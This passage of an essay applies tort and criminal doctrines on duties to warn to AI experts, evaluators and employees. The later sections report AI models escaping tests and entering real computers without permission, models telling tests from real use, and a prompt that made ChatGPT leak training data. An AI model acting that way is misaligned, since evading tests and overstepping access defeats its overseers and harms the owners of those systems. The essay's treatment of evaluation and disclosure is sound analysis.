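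A creator's knowledge matters when deciding whether he has broken the duty. Stapleton, in *The Risk Architecture of the Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2009), quotes a comment from a 2005 draft of section 39 that says creators can owe the duty without knowing that they have created a risk, but cannot break it until the risk is objectively foreseeable. Burke would therefore have owed the town a duty from the time his pipe began to leak, but he would not have broken it while a reasonable workshop owner had no reason to look under the floor. This is close to the earlier distinction between grounds and conditions, since creating the hazard gives Burke the duty, and what he knows or should know determines whether he has broken it. "Should know" can be demanding, since courts hold manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert.

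Two limits keep the rule from covering everything that follows from a person's conduct. First, the harm must be characteristic of the conduct. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, Bill takes his friend Mike to a basketball game, and Mike, upset by the result, falls down the stairs. Mike would not have fallen if Bill had left him at home, but falling down stairs is not a characteristic risk of taking a friend to a game, so Bill has no duty under section 39 to help him. Poisoned groundwater, by contrast, is a harm people expect from leaking solvent. Second, the creator owes only reasonable care. On some roads, a driver whose car has stalled may reasonably just wait.

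Courts seldom use the rule, even in the many states that have adopted it. In *The Paradox of Continuing Risk*, Cardi, Jenne and Villarreal (2025) counted thirty-one jurisdictions that had adopted it, meaning only that at least one court there had applied it and none had rejected it. Jotwell reports from an earlier draft that courts cite it frequently only in Texas and West Virginia, and that in all other jurisdictions fewer than ten cases have relied on it. The researchers also found many cases in which the rule would clearly have imposed a duty on the defendant. In many of these, the court debated duty exhaustively without mentioning the rule. They suggest that lawyers don't argue the rule because judges don't apply it, and judges don't apply it because lawyers don't argue it, or that both think it too open-ended.

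### Minnesota and Arizona

Another possible explanation is that courts can often reach the same result without the rule, as in the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Domagala v. Rolland* (2011). Eric Rolland was landscaping a relative's yard with a skid loader, a small machine that takes attachments such as a bucket. Debris had jammed one of the two levers that released the bucket, so he opened the other and shook the bucket while it hung from a single pin. He later admitted that this was "very" dangerous. Bradley Domagala walked up with his hands raised, their signal for talking, and Rolland raised his own to show that he was not touching the controls. Domagala pulled a rock out of the jammed lever and released it. The bucket fell on his foot, and he lost three toes.

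The trial judge told the jury that Rolland had no duty to warn. During their deliberations, the jurors asked whether this meant he had no obligation to try to keep Domagala away from the machine. The judge would not explain further, and the jury found that Rolland had not been negligent.

The state's highest court ordered a new trial. It relied on ordinary negligence and refused to adopt section 321 of the Second Restatement, an older version of the continuing-risk rule, because other courts had criticized that section as vague and too broad. Under ordinary negligence, a person whose own conduct creates a foreseeable risk must take reasonable care, which can include giving a warning. The jury might decide that Rolland should have shouted, or that he had taken enough care in some other way. But if the two men had been in a special relationship that created a specific duty to warn, silence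 alone could have put Rolland in breach.

The court also had to explain an earlier case, *Harper v. Herman*, in which a guest dived from a boat into shallow water and was paralyzed. The boat's owner had no duty to warn him. According to the Minnesota Supreme Court, anchoring a boat in shallow water does not create a foreseeable risk to others, and the guest created the danger himself when he dived into water of unknown depth. A different court might say that someone who brings guests to swim in a particular spot helps to create the risks of swimming there. The court decided who created the danger in a few sentences, and that decision settled the owner's liability.

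Minnesota's approach handles Rolland's case well, since he could see the danger while he was creating it. The Dalkon Shield doctor could not have foreseen the danger when he implanted the device, so it is less clear that a duty arising from foreseeable risk covers his later silence. Stapleton points out the same gap in section 7, the Third Restatement's general rule, with the example of a person who carefully gives a neighbor a tin of food and learns only later that it is adulterated. On one reading, he met his duty by taking care when he gave it, and any duty to warn must come from another rule, which section 39 is supposed to provide. Abbott falls between Rolland and the person with the tin, because her weld passed every inspection, but anyone who stores solvent can foresee that a tank might leak.

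The Arizona Supreme Court took a much narrower view in *Quiroz v. Alcoa* (2018). The family of Ernest Quiroz sued after he died of mesothelioma, a cancer associated with asbestos. They alleged that his father had worked at a Reynolds plant from 1948 to 1983 and carried asbestos fibers home on his clothes, and that Ernest had breathed them in as a child between 1952 and 1970. They complained, among other things, that the company never warned the father about this danger. The court decided, five to two, that the company had owed Ernest no duty.

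In Arizona, a duty has to come from a special relationship or from public policy, which courts find mainly in statutes. Ernest was not the company's employee, and his family cited no statute that would have protected him. They also relied on section 7 of the Third Restatement, under which a person who creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of care. The majority rejected that rule, reasoning that nearly anyone who causes an injury has created a risk of it, so everyone would always owe a duty to everyone else. Under that rule, the company would have owed a duty to the father's babysitters, dentists and fellow church members, and to his children's playmates if the children passed the fibers on. The dissenting judges replied that plaintiffs would still have to prove carelessness and causation, and that courts could make exceptions. Courts in California, New Jersey and Tennessee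 have found that employers owe a duty in similar cases, because the employers could foresee that workers would carry asbestos home.

The majority's worry about limitless liability is serious, but it applies more to paying compensation than to giving a warning. A single warning to the father to change his clothes before he left the plant would have helped protect all the babysitters and playmates, without the company having to find them.

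Minnesota and Arizona disagree about whether creating a hazard is enough to establish a duty of care. In Minnesota, a person who creates a foreseeable danger owes reasonable care to the people it foreseeably threatens, while in Arizona the injured person has to show a relationship or a public policy that required the care. Abbott could still be liable in Arizona, because the state's Supreme Court noted that landowners can be liable for nuisance when pollution from their land spreads, and that federal statutes impose liability for releasing hazardous substances. But those rules concern the solvent itself, and a negligence claim about her week of silence would be much harder to win. Arizona courts leave most new duties to legislatures, which also created the recent duties of AI developers to report dangers.

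### Tarasoff and duties based on knowledge

*Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) did more than any other case to make knowledge legally important. A patient told a psychologist at the university that he intended to kill a young woman. The campus police detained him briefly and let him go, nobody warned her or her family, and he killed her. Although the psychologist had done nothing to put the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, in danger, the California Supreme Court decided that a therapist who determines that a patient is seriously dangerous must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim, for example by warning them.

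The court based this duty on the relationship between the therapist and the patient. Cardi calls this a dramatic expansion of the law, since the therapist had no relationship with the victim, and he finds the court's explanation unhelpful. The court said little more than that treating a patient involves a therapist enough to make him partly responsible for the safety of people the patient threatens. It then weighed the protection of victims against confidentiality and the risk of false alarms, and concluded that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins". The court also refused to apply section 321 to the police, who had released the patient, so its decision did not rest on the idea of a continuing risk.

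The psychologist's duty to warn depended on both his knowledge and his relationship with the patient. A passenger who overheard the patient on a bus would have known the same thing but had no duty to warn, and a therapist whose patient threatens nobody has nobody to warn. Because of the relationship, the law expected something of the psychologist, and his knowledge turned that into a duty to a particular woman. Litigation over the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, raises the question of whether an AI developer's knowledge about a user can have a similar effect.

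Most American states have adopted some version of *Tarasoff*, though some limit the duty to explicit threats against an identified person. Cardi lists four states that have rejected *Tarasoff*. Minnesota's statute requires licensed professionals to report serious and specific threats of violence, while Iowa's only permits them to.

Courts have applied similar reasoning to physicians, in one case long before *Tarasoff*. In 1928, the Ohio Supreme Court decided that a doctor treating a smallpox patient had to take care to warn people he knew were dangerously close to the patient. Other courts have required warnings about tuberculosis and meningitis. The seriousness of the disease may matter, since an Ohio appeals court later dismissed a case about a failure to warn of genital warts. The Third Restatement takes no position on physicians. Cardi thinks this misdescribes the law, because most courts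 that have faced the question recognize the duty.

The psychologist in *Tarasoff* meets all four of the criteria that Bachar finds behind courts' decisions about warnings:

- **Expertise.** He had the training to judge whether a patient was dangerous.
- **Certainty.** He had credible information about what the patient intended to do.
- **Cost.** A warning would have breached confidentiality, but that was a small price compared with a woman's life.
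- **Position of power or special capacity.** His role gave him access to the patient and a chance to act. A spouse or a family member can have a special capacity too.

Courts tend to impose a duty on someone who meets all four criteria, at least in medicine and mental health. Bachar would drop the first criterion. She argues that a person with credible knowledge of future harm should not escape a duty because they lack professional training. She adds that the case for a duty may even be stronger without a professional role, because a warning then does not damage trust in a profession. Dropping the criterion would matter for a former employer, who needs no expertise to know that he dismissed a man for abusing colleagues.

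Bachar wants the law to require many more warnings, but she proposes a legal duty only for implicated bystanders, whom she calls the "easier" cases. She calls true bystanders like Castro the "harder" cases, and her proposal would leave him with at most a moral duty.

Bachar offers courts two ways to impose a duty to warn in the easier cases. The bolder way is to reverse the no-duty rule, so that people would have to warn others unless the situation made a warning inappropriate. She argues for this from both solidarity and self-interest. She answers the objection that the common law is too individualistic for such a duty by arguing that even a thorough individualist wants others to tell him about dangers he faces. The more cautious way is to keep the rule and treat an implicated bystander's link to the wrongdoer or victim as a special relationship, as the court did in *Tarasoff*.

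Another objection is that a duty to warn would encourage false accusations and invade people's privacy. Bachar's example of voluntary warnings is a network of Facebook groups where women share information about men they have dated. Critics complain that the men can do little to check or contest what people write about them. Bachar accepts that courts would have to balance a duty to warn against defamation and privacy law. She also suggests that legislatures could fund official channels for warnings, modeled on the National Practitioner Data Bank, which holds information on medical malpractice settlements. Such a channel would also help Castro, because she could send her readings to an official who would check them before alarming the town.

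### Criminal law in England and Germany

Criminal courts have made a similar distinction. In 1980, James Miller fell asleep with a lit cigarette in a house where he was squatting in Birmingham, England. He woke to find his mattress smoldering, moved to another room and went back to sleep. The house caught fire, and a jury convicted him of arson. The case was difficult for the prosecution because Miller had started the fire by accident and, once he knew about it, did nothing to stop it.

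The House of Lords upheld the conviction in *R v Miller* (1983). Lord Diplock reasoned that someone who discovers he has accidentally started a fire is responsible for doing what he can to prevent or reduce the damage, for instance by calling the fire brigade. If he intentionally or recklessly fails to do this, he can be guilty even though he was blameless when the fire began. If another squatter with no connection to the fire had noticed the mattress and gone back to bed, he would have committed no crime. Lord Diplock's rule is nearly the continuing-risk rule, except that Miller had to become aware of the fire before his inaction could make him guilty. An English court following *Miller* could convict someone in Abbott's position but would have to acquit someone in Burke's of the same crime.

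German law punishes bystanders as well, but much more lightly. Under section 323c of the German Criminal Code, anyone who fails to give necessary and reasonably expected help in an accident or a common danger faces a fine or up to one year in prison. Section 13 treats an omission like an act only if the defendant was a "guarantor", someone with a legal duty to prevent the harm. Parents are guarantors for their children. People can also become guarantors through earlier dangerous conduct, which German lawyers call *Ingerenz*.

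The Federal Court of Justice applied this doctrine to a company's managers in its leather-spray decision of July 6, 1990. From late 1980, the company received reports that people had become ill after using its leather sprays, some of them with fluid in their lungs. The managers met to discuss the reports in May 1981. Nobody had identified a toxic ingredient, and the managers decided to improve the warnings on the cans but not to recall the sprays. More people then fell ill. The court largely upheld the managers' convictions for bodily injury, including injury by omission, reasoning that a company must recall a dangerous product it has put on the market. It also held that a manager could not avoid liability by arguing that the others would have outvoted him.

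The court formally required more than the Restatement does, because the earlier conduct had to be objectively contrary to duty. But it held that selling a product that endangers its users meets this requirement even if the sellers were not at fault at the time. Critics have objected that the requirement then excludes almost nothing, since any conduct can look contrary to duty once it has turned out to be dangerous. In practice the result is close to section 39. The managers also had less evidence of danger than the defendant in *Miller*, who could see his mattress burning. They knew only of a pattern of illnesses with no known cause, but the court still expected them to act.

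The penalties differ greatly. If Castro's silence let someone die, she could face at most a year in prison for failing to help. If Abbott became a guarantor by letting the solvent escape, and knowingly accepted that someone would die of it, she could face five to fifteen years for intentional homicide by omission. The court may reduce that range because the crime was an omission, but the maximum would still be eleven years and three months. If Abbott was only careless about the death, the maximum is five years.

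These figures exaggerate how much worse German law considers the creator's silence than the bystander's. A bystander commits the lesser offense by failing to help, even if the victim survives. To convict Abbott of homicide, a court would have to find that someone had died and that a warning would almost certainly have prevented the death. The longer sentence is therefore for the death as well as the failure to help. Still, the law holds only the guarantor responsible for the death, even if the bystander knew just as much and could have prevented it just as easily.

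### What counts as creating a risk

Lawyers usually classify the continuing-risk rule as an "affirmative duty", a category that Abraham and Kendrick think is a mistake. A driver who fails to brake has failed to do something, yet courts call this misfeasance. A landlord who fails to improve a building's security has likewise failed to foresee a risk and guard against it, yet courts treat the landlord's duty as affirmative and exceptional. Abraham and Kendrick see no real difference between the two cases, and argue that the supposedly exceptional duties involve ordinary negligence. *Domagala* supports them, since the court found, without relying on any exception, that Rolland might have had a duty to warn.

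If Abraham and Kendrick are right, lawyers could drop the label "affirmative duty" and still distinguish Abbott from Castro. They say that criticizing the no-duty rule is not their main purpose, and a driver still contributes to a collision in a way that someone standing on the corner does not. Their argument does show that the distinction cannot be between acting and failing to act, since neither Abbott nor Castro is making the call this week. The difference has to lie in Abbott's conduct as a whole, which includes storing the solvent that leaked. *Tarasoff* is harder to explain this way. A therapist does not normally make a patient more dangerous by listening to him, so even if the therapist's duty is one of ordinary care, it does not arise from having created the risk.

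But if conduct as a whole matters, so does the meaning of "creating a risk", and Stapleton complains that the drafters of the Third Restatement never defined it. A 2004 draft stated that conduct which is a factual cause of harm necessarily "created a risk" of it. Suppose someone walks past a baby drowning in a puddle. The baby would have lived if he had stopped, so most courts would call his failure to stop a factual cause of the death, and the draft would have counted him as having created the risk. The drafters removed the statement after criticism, but kept a note suggesting that courts ask whether the harm would have occurred if the person had never existed. Kagan's king, who refuses to feed his brother, is also a problem for this test, because the brother would have had the throne if the king had never existed.

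Under a better definition, which Stapleton worked out from the drafters' examples, a person creates a risk by an affirmative act that raises the total physical risk to others above what it would have been without the act. This covers Abbott and Burke but not Castro. The comparison is sometimes hard to make. If a shop stays open late in a dangerous neighborhood and a robber attacks a customer outside, the shop has created a risk only if the customer would have been safer if it had closed earlier, and he might then have gone to another shop on an equally dangerous street.

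Stapleton also considers a shopkeeper who carefully locks a gun in a box on a high shelf and then does nothing with it for years. She has no doubt courts would say he owes a duty the whole time, although his only affirmative act was putting the gun away. She calls section 39's attempt to deal with such cases "incoherent" and would replace it with duties based on control over a dangerous thing, including a duty to act if that control is lost.

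Her proposal fits Abbott, who controlled the tank and has lost control of what was in it. It is less clear what it would require of the Dalkon Shield doctor, who deliberately gave up control of the device when he implanted it, rather than losing it. The two tests could also give different results for Doyle if he had sold Burke the leaking pipe. The drafters understand creating a risk broadly enough to include supplying a product, so Doyle might have to warn Burke once he learned that the pipes were faulty. If control were the test, he could argue that he had no control over the pipe after Burke carried it out of the shop.

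## What independent experts owe when they know of AI risks

Courts in most American states would let Castro keep her readings to herself, but she would still be wrong to do so. The moral case against her silence cannot depend on what she did to the well, because she did nothing to it. If that case is sound, it should also apply to independent experts on AI. The argument goes as follows:

1. A hazard could do grave harm to many people.
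2. Those people do not know about it, so they cannot protect themselves.
3. An expert knows about it and could tell them at a modest cost to herself.
4. Few other people could tell them.
5. Anyone who could help to prevent grave harm at a modest cost ought to do so, especially if few others could.
6. So the expert ought to tell them.

Hardly anyone would dispute the principle in step 5, so the argument rests mostly on whether the facts fit it. For AI, whether they fit depends on what kind of thing the expert knows.

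Some experts have a specific finding. In 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues discovered that ChatGPT, when told to repeat the word "poem" forever, would eventually print passages from its training data, including a real person's contact details. None of them had built ChatGPT, though several worked for Google, a competitor of its maker, OpenAI. They told OpenAI what they had found and gave it ninety days before publishing. The case is much like Castro's water sample, because the people whose details might leak did not know and the researchers could prove their finding.

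Other experts have only a general judgment, such as that future AI systems may escape human control, but the possible harm is far worse. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, half gave at least a 5 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. A chemist who saw a 5 percent chance that the water would kill the whole town would have to tell people. However, Castro's instrument has a known margin of error, while nobody can check an estimate of extinction against past cases.

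It is also harder to show that the public doesn't know about the risks. By September 2026, the heads of AI companies were telling reporters that their systems could endanger humanity, so another professor repeating this would tell people little. The public knew much less about the particulars, such as what unreleased models could do. A bare warning about general dangers is now less useful than evidence, and few independent experts have the evidence.

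Some experts risk much more than others by speaking out. A professor with a secure job risks little by publishing an opinion. An outsider who probes a model for weaknesses may break the developer's terms of use, and the developer may close her account or threaten legal action.

Engineers have long accepted a duty to disclose dangers they know about. The US National Society of Professional Engineers tells its members to put public safety first. If someone overrules their judgment in a way that endangers life or property, members must notify their employer and any other appropriate authority. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, adopted a code in 2018 that obliges members to report signs of system risks that might result in harm. But someone who accepts a code has in effect made a promise, so her duty no longer rests on knowledge alone. AI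 researchers also don't have to join either society.

In *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003), the philosopher Heather Douglas argued that scientists, like everyone else, must consider the foreseeable consequences of their mistakes, whether or not they have promised to. In her view, they could hand this responsibility to others only by letting those people supervise the research closely. Few people outside the field understand AI research well enough to supervise it, so much of the responsibility stays with the experts.

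### When many experts know the same thing

If a hundred chemists had tested the town's water in the same week, each might assume that somebody else had called. John Darley and Bibb Latané studied this problem in 1968 by letting students overhear what sounded like a seizure over an intercom. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear it, 85 percent went for help before it ended, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others were listening.

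Silence can become more likely as more people know of a hazard, even if nobody is confused about what is happening. In the sociologist Andreas Diekmann's "volunteer's dilemma" (1985), one warning is enough to protect everyone, and each person would rather give it than let the harm happen, but would prefer that somebody else did. Let *c* be what a person loses by warning and *b* what each person loses if the harm happens. With *n* people who all reason alike, each is indifferent between speaking and keeping quiet when *c* equals *b* times the chance that the other *n* − 1 all keep quiet. The chance that nobody speaks is then (*c*/*b*) raised to the power *n*/(*n* − 1). If *c* is a tenth of *b*, that chance is 1 percent with two people and nearly 8 percent with ten.

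Diekmann's model describes people who consider only what they themselves stand to gain or lose, so it cannot show what they owe. But it does show why a hundred chemists should not each take on a hundredth of the duty to warn the town. A better view is that each of them must make sure that someone competent has told the town. A chemist can do this by calling the waterworks and asking. Once the town knows, the others have no further duty to warn it.

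AI experts have tried to meet their duty together. In February 2026, more than a hundred of them, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, published the second International AI Safety Report, backed by more than thirty countries and international organizations. They wrote that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a test could miss a dangerous ability. They judged that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed to escape human control, and reported wide disagreement about how likely such an escape was. An expert who agrees with these findings has little reason to repeat them.

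She still has reason to speak if she learns something new, because a report like this appears about once a year. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reported that, the summer after the report came out, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had escaped from tests and got into real computers without permission. These incidents fell well short of a lasting loss of control, but nobody should have waited for the next edition to disclose them.

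An expert who makes a specific finding may be the only person with a duty to disclose it. For example, the researchers who made ChatGPT print its training data could not assume that anyone else had noticed the problem.

### False alarms

If an expert warns people about ten dangers, each with a 10 percent chance of happening, she should expect nine of them not to happen. Every warning may have been justified, but after nine that came to nothing, people will probably have stopped listening to her, and they may have stopped listening to her colleagues too. The Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics cautions that "capricious or misguided reporting of risks can itself be harmful".

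The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how much evidence scientists need before they accept a claim depends on how bad a mistake would be. The same reasoning gives a rough rule for warnings. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *H* the harm that a warning would prevent and *C* the damage a false alarm would do. A warning is worth giving if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *H*). If the harm is ninety-nine times as bad as a false alarm, the expert should speak when the chance is above 1 percent.

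Lost credibility belongs in *C*, because people may die if they ignore the next warning. But if *H* is human extinction, almost any probability will be high enough to require disclosure, and experts would have to sound the alarm about every disaster they can imagine. So the rule needs a limit on what counts as a probability. An expert should be able to say where her number came from and what evidence would lower it.

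It also helps that experts have options between alarm and silence. Castro can give her readings to the waterworks and ask for a second test before anyone raises an alarm. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, did something similar when it examined whether Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own research was becoming dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Readers learned that something had changed, and METR will not have been wrong if no catastrophe follows.

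### Experts who think the danger is exaggerated

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. For years he has dismissed the fear that AI will wipe out humanity. He argues that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, will not lead to human-level intelligence. He has warned that laws based on the fear of extinction could leave AI in the hands of a few large companies.

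If LeCun is right, false alarms are doing harm, most people cannot tell that they are false, and he is unusually well placed to correct them. He would then have a duty to dissent for the same reason that Castro has a duty to call the town. If only worried experts had a duty to speak, the public would hear mostly from them and would overestimate the danger.

Mistaken reassurance can be worse than a mistaken alarm. In March 2009, after months of small tremors around L'Aquila in Italy, the civil protection official Bernardo De Bernardinis told an interviewer that the tremors were a good sign because they released energy. Six days later an earthquake killed more than three hundred people. Relatives said that some of the dead had stayed indoors because they felt reassured. An Italian court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter. Appeal judges later acquitted the scientists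 but upheld his conviction, with a shorter sentence. Reassurance from an expert may lead people to drop precautions they would have taken if the expert had said nothing.

Sceptics should therefore be careful about what they are denying. Even if language models never reach human-level intelligence, they could still be dangerous, as the break-ins during the summer of 2026 showed. And when experts disagree, even someone who mostly sides with the sceptics has reason for concern. Suppose someone thinks LeCun, who sees no danger, is nine times as likely to be right as a colleague who sees a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. That person should still put the chance of catastrophe at about 1 percent, and a town would not drink water that had a 1 percent chance of killing everyone.

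Sceptics and worried experts should both say what they stand to gain. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025 and then founded a company to build a different kind of AI, so he benefits if people lose faith in language models. On the worried side, METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, and donors would presumably give less if they thought AI was safe. Neither fact shows that anybody is wrong, but people who cannot judge the technical arguments need to know both.

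### Independence and access

An outsider can assess a model with less reason than its developer to want a particular answer. A developer's employees want to find that a model is safe, because otherwise they may not be able to sell it. OpenAI has itself written that outside assessors protect against "self-confirmation". METR takes no payment for its work, although companies have given it access and free use of their models.

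Outsiders usually lack the access they would need to use this advantage, as Castro would if Abbott let her test a glass of water but not see the tank. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) why examining only the finished model is not enough. The worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before its release. Whether a model is dangerous can also depend on how well the company monitors it, which no test of the model alone would reveal. And a model may behave differently if it recognizes it is being tested.

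Shayne Longpre and colleagues observed in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that people who find flaws in software have established ways to report them, while people who find flaws in AI systems often do not know whom to tell and may face legal threats. To make better use of outsiders who have only public access, they proposed that researchers describe flaws in a standard form and follow agreed rules when looking for them. Developers would invite reports about a broad range of flaws and promise not to punish anyone who searched in good faith. Someone would also coordinate the reports so that they reached everyone affected.

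Coordination matters because a trick that gets past one company's safeguards often works on other companies' models, so a researcher who tells only the first company has warned too few people. Protection from lawsuits also weakens her main excuse for keeping quiet. Bachar makes a similar point about bystanders in general: the law can make a moral duty to warn easier to fulfill. But neither coordination nor legal protection would help a researcher discover a danger in a model she is not allowed to see.

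METR's work at Anthropic in the fall of 2026 showed that careful outsiders had underestimated the danger from accelerating AI development because they could see only the public models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR spent about eleven weeks analyzing internal data and interviewed employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the estimate is uncertain, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It thought that AI itself was responsible for much of the change, and concluded that the company's public report understated the acceleration. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, although people inside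 the companies had been warning of it.

METR's researchers reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that they had been free to share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Readers therefore have to take much of the assessment on trust, though independent experts were supposed to make that unnecessary.

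Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he replied that a full account of what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would also show others how to go faster. His second reason is good, because disclosure that makes a hazard worse defeats its own purpose. But it is also convenient for a company with competitors, and the public cannot tell how much of the evidence he withheld for safety and how much for commercial reasons.

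In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers send details of how they build their models only to governments, and information about risks and safeguards to independent experts and other developers as well. They admitted that the two categories overlap. Information about how fast AI is speeding up AI research belongs in both, so under their scheme a government could see evidence that Anthropic kept from its competitors, provided the government had staff who could understand it and keep it secure.

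### The embedded-evaluator promises

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. By the end of November, Anthropic had come closer to keeping its promise.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started work. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' design. Anthropic may require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question, but may not veto METR's findings. Other evaluators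 have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is examining one chapter of a company report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic has also appointed the consulting firm Accenture, whose independence is easier to question. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may be large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but it has a reason to stay on good terms with a business partner.

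OpenAI began later and offered less. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four assessors. METR will look for bad behavior in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and other misbehavior. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine human control, according to the group's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

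Under some of its conditions, Apollo can do far less than an employee can. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve the company before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the arrangement did not meet Altman's promise, a conclusion that is hard to dispute on the published terms.

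Apollo also may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In the town, if a foreman told Castro that the tank leaks, she would need Abbott to confirm it in writing before she could tell anyone. If Abbott refused, Castro could at least say so, as Apollo can if OpenAI refuses. Apollo may also explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

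An evaluator who accepts such terms learns more but is less free to disclose it. Her promise of confidentiality has some moral weight, partly because breaking it might lead companies to deny access to every other evaluator. But it cannot cancel her duty to people outside the company, who never agreed to it. So she should refuse any contract that would stop her from warning people about a grave and imminent danger, even if she agrees to keep technical details private. People may also worry less about a company once they hear that outsiders are checking it, so she takes on a new duty to tell them what she was not able to check.

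### Employees who speak out

Employees can see more than most evaluators, but they are not independent, and some of them helped create the hazard. A researcher who trains models is in the position closest to Abbott's. A colleague who only tests them is still closer to Abbott than Castro is, because the tester works for the creator and may have helped make the product ready for sale.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies had a lot of non-public information about the risks of their systems and only weak obligations to share it. Without effective government oversight, they wrote, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. Until the month before, departing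 OpenAI employees who refused to promise not to criticize the company risked losing equity they had already earned.

The signatories asked companies to give up such agreements where they covered criticism about risks, to create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. They also wanted protection for employees who made confidential information about risks public after other methods had failed. They noted that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity, but many of the dangers they feared involved nothing illegal. Legislators have since begun to fill this gap.

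The letter claimed a right to warn, not a duty, but how strongly the duty binds depends partly on whether the right is protected. An employee who would lose her savings by speaking out has a serious excuse for keeping quiet. If her company stopped punishing people for speaking out, she would lose much of that excuse.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its basic knowledge. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives", and he warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". ETV Bharat reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he had been at Anthropic for only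 four months and left before any of his equity vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value.

That is good evidence that he meant what he said, though not that he was right. He also told a reporter that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried that the race would eventually force companies to cut corners. The headline of Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) described him as alarmed by what he had seen in three years at the lab, which could have misled readers into thinking that he had watched Anthropic behave recklessly for years.

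Most of what Coxon said therefore repeated warnings that outsiders had already given, but he could add testimony about his colleagues. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes him as saying that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press but express fear in private. Outsiders could not have known this. He published no documents to support it, but Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI do what people intend, lent it some support. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Hubinger's public reply that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet.

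Coxon's work on pretraining gives him a stronger reason to speak than an outside expert with the same opinion has, because he may have helped build what he fears. By resigning, he stopped contributing to it and became freer to talk, but he could no longer see what happened next. Employees who stay can keep watching, though speaking out may be harder for them. That fall, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, who later said they worried the company was retreating from its promise about embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly.

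## The creator's duty to find out

An expert can only warn people about a hazard she has found. If Castro had drunk the tap water and gone home without testing it, nobody would think she had wronged the town, even though a chemist could have discovered the danger in an afternoon. But if Burke had pumped solvent through his own pipe under his floor for twenty years without once checking for leaks, people would expect him to explain why he didn't know about the leak.

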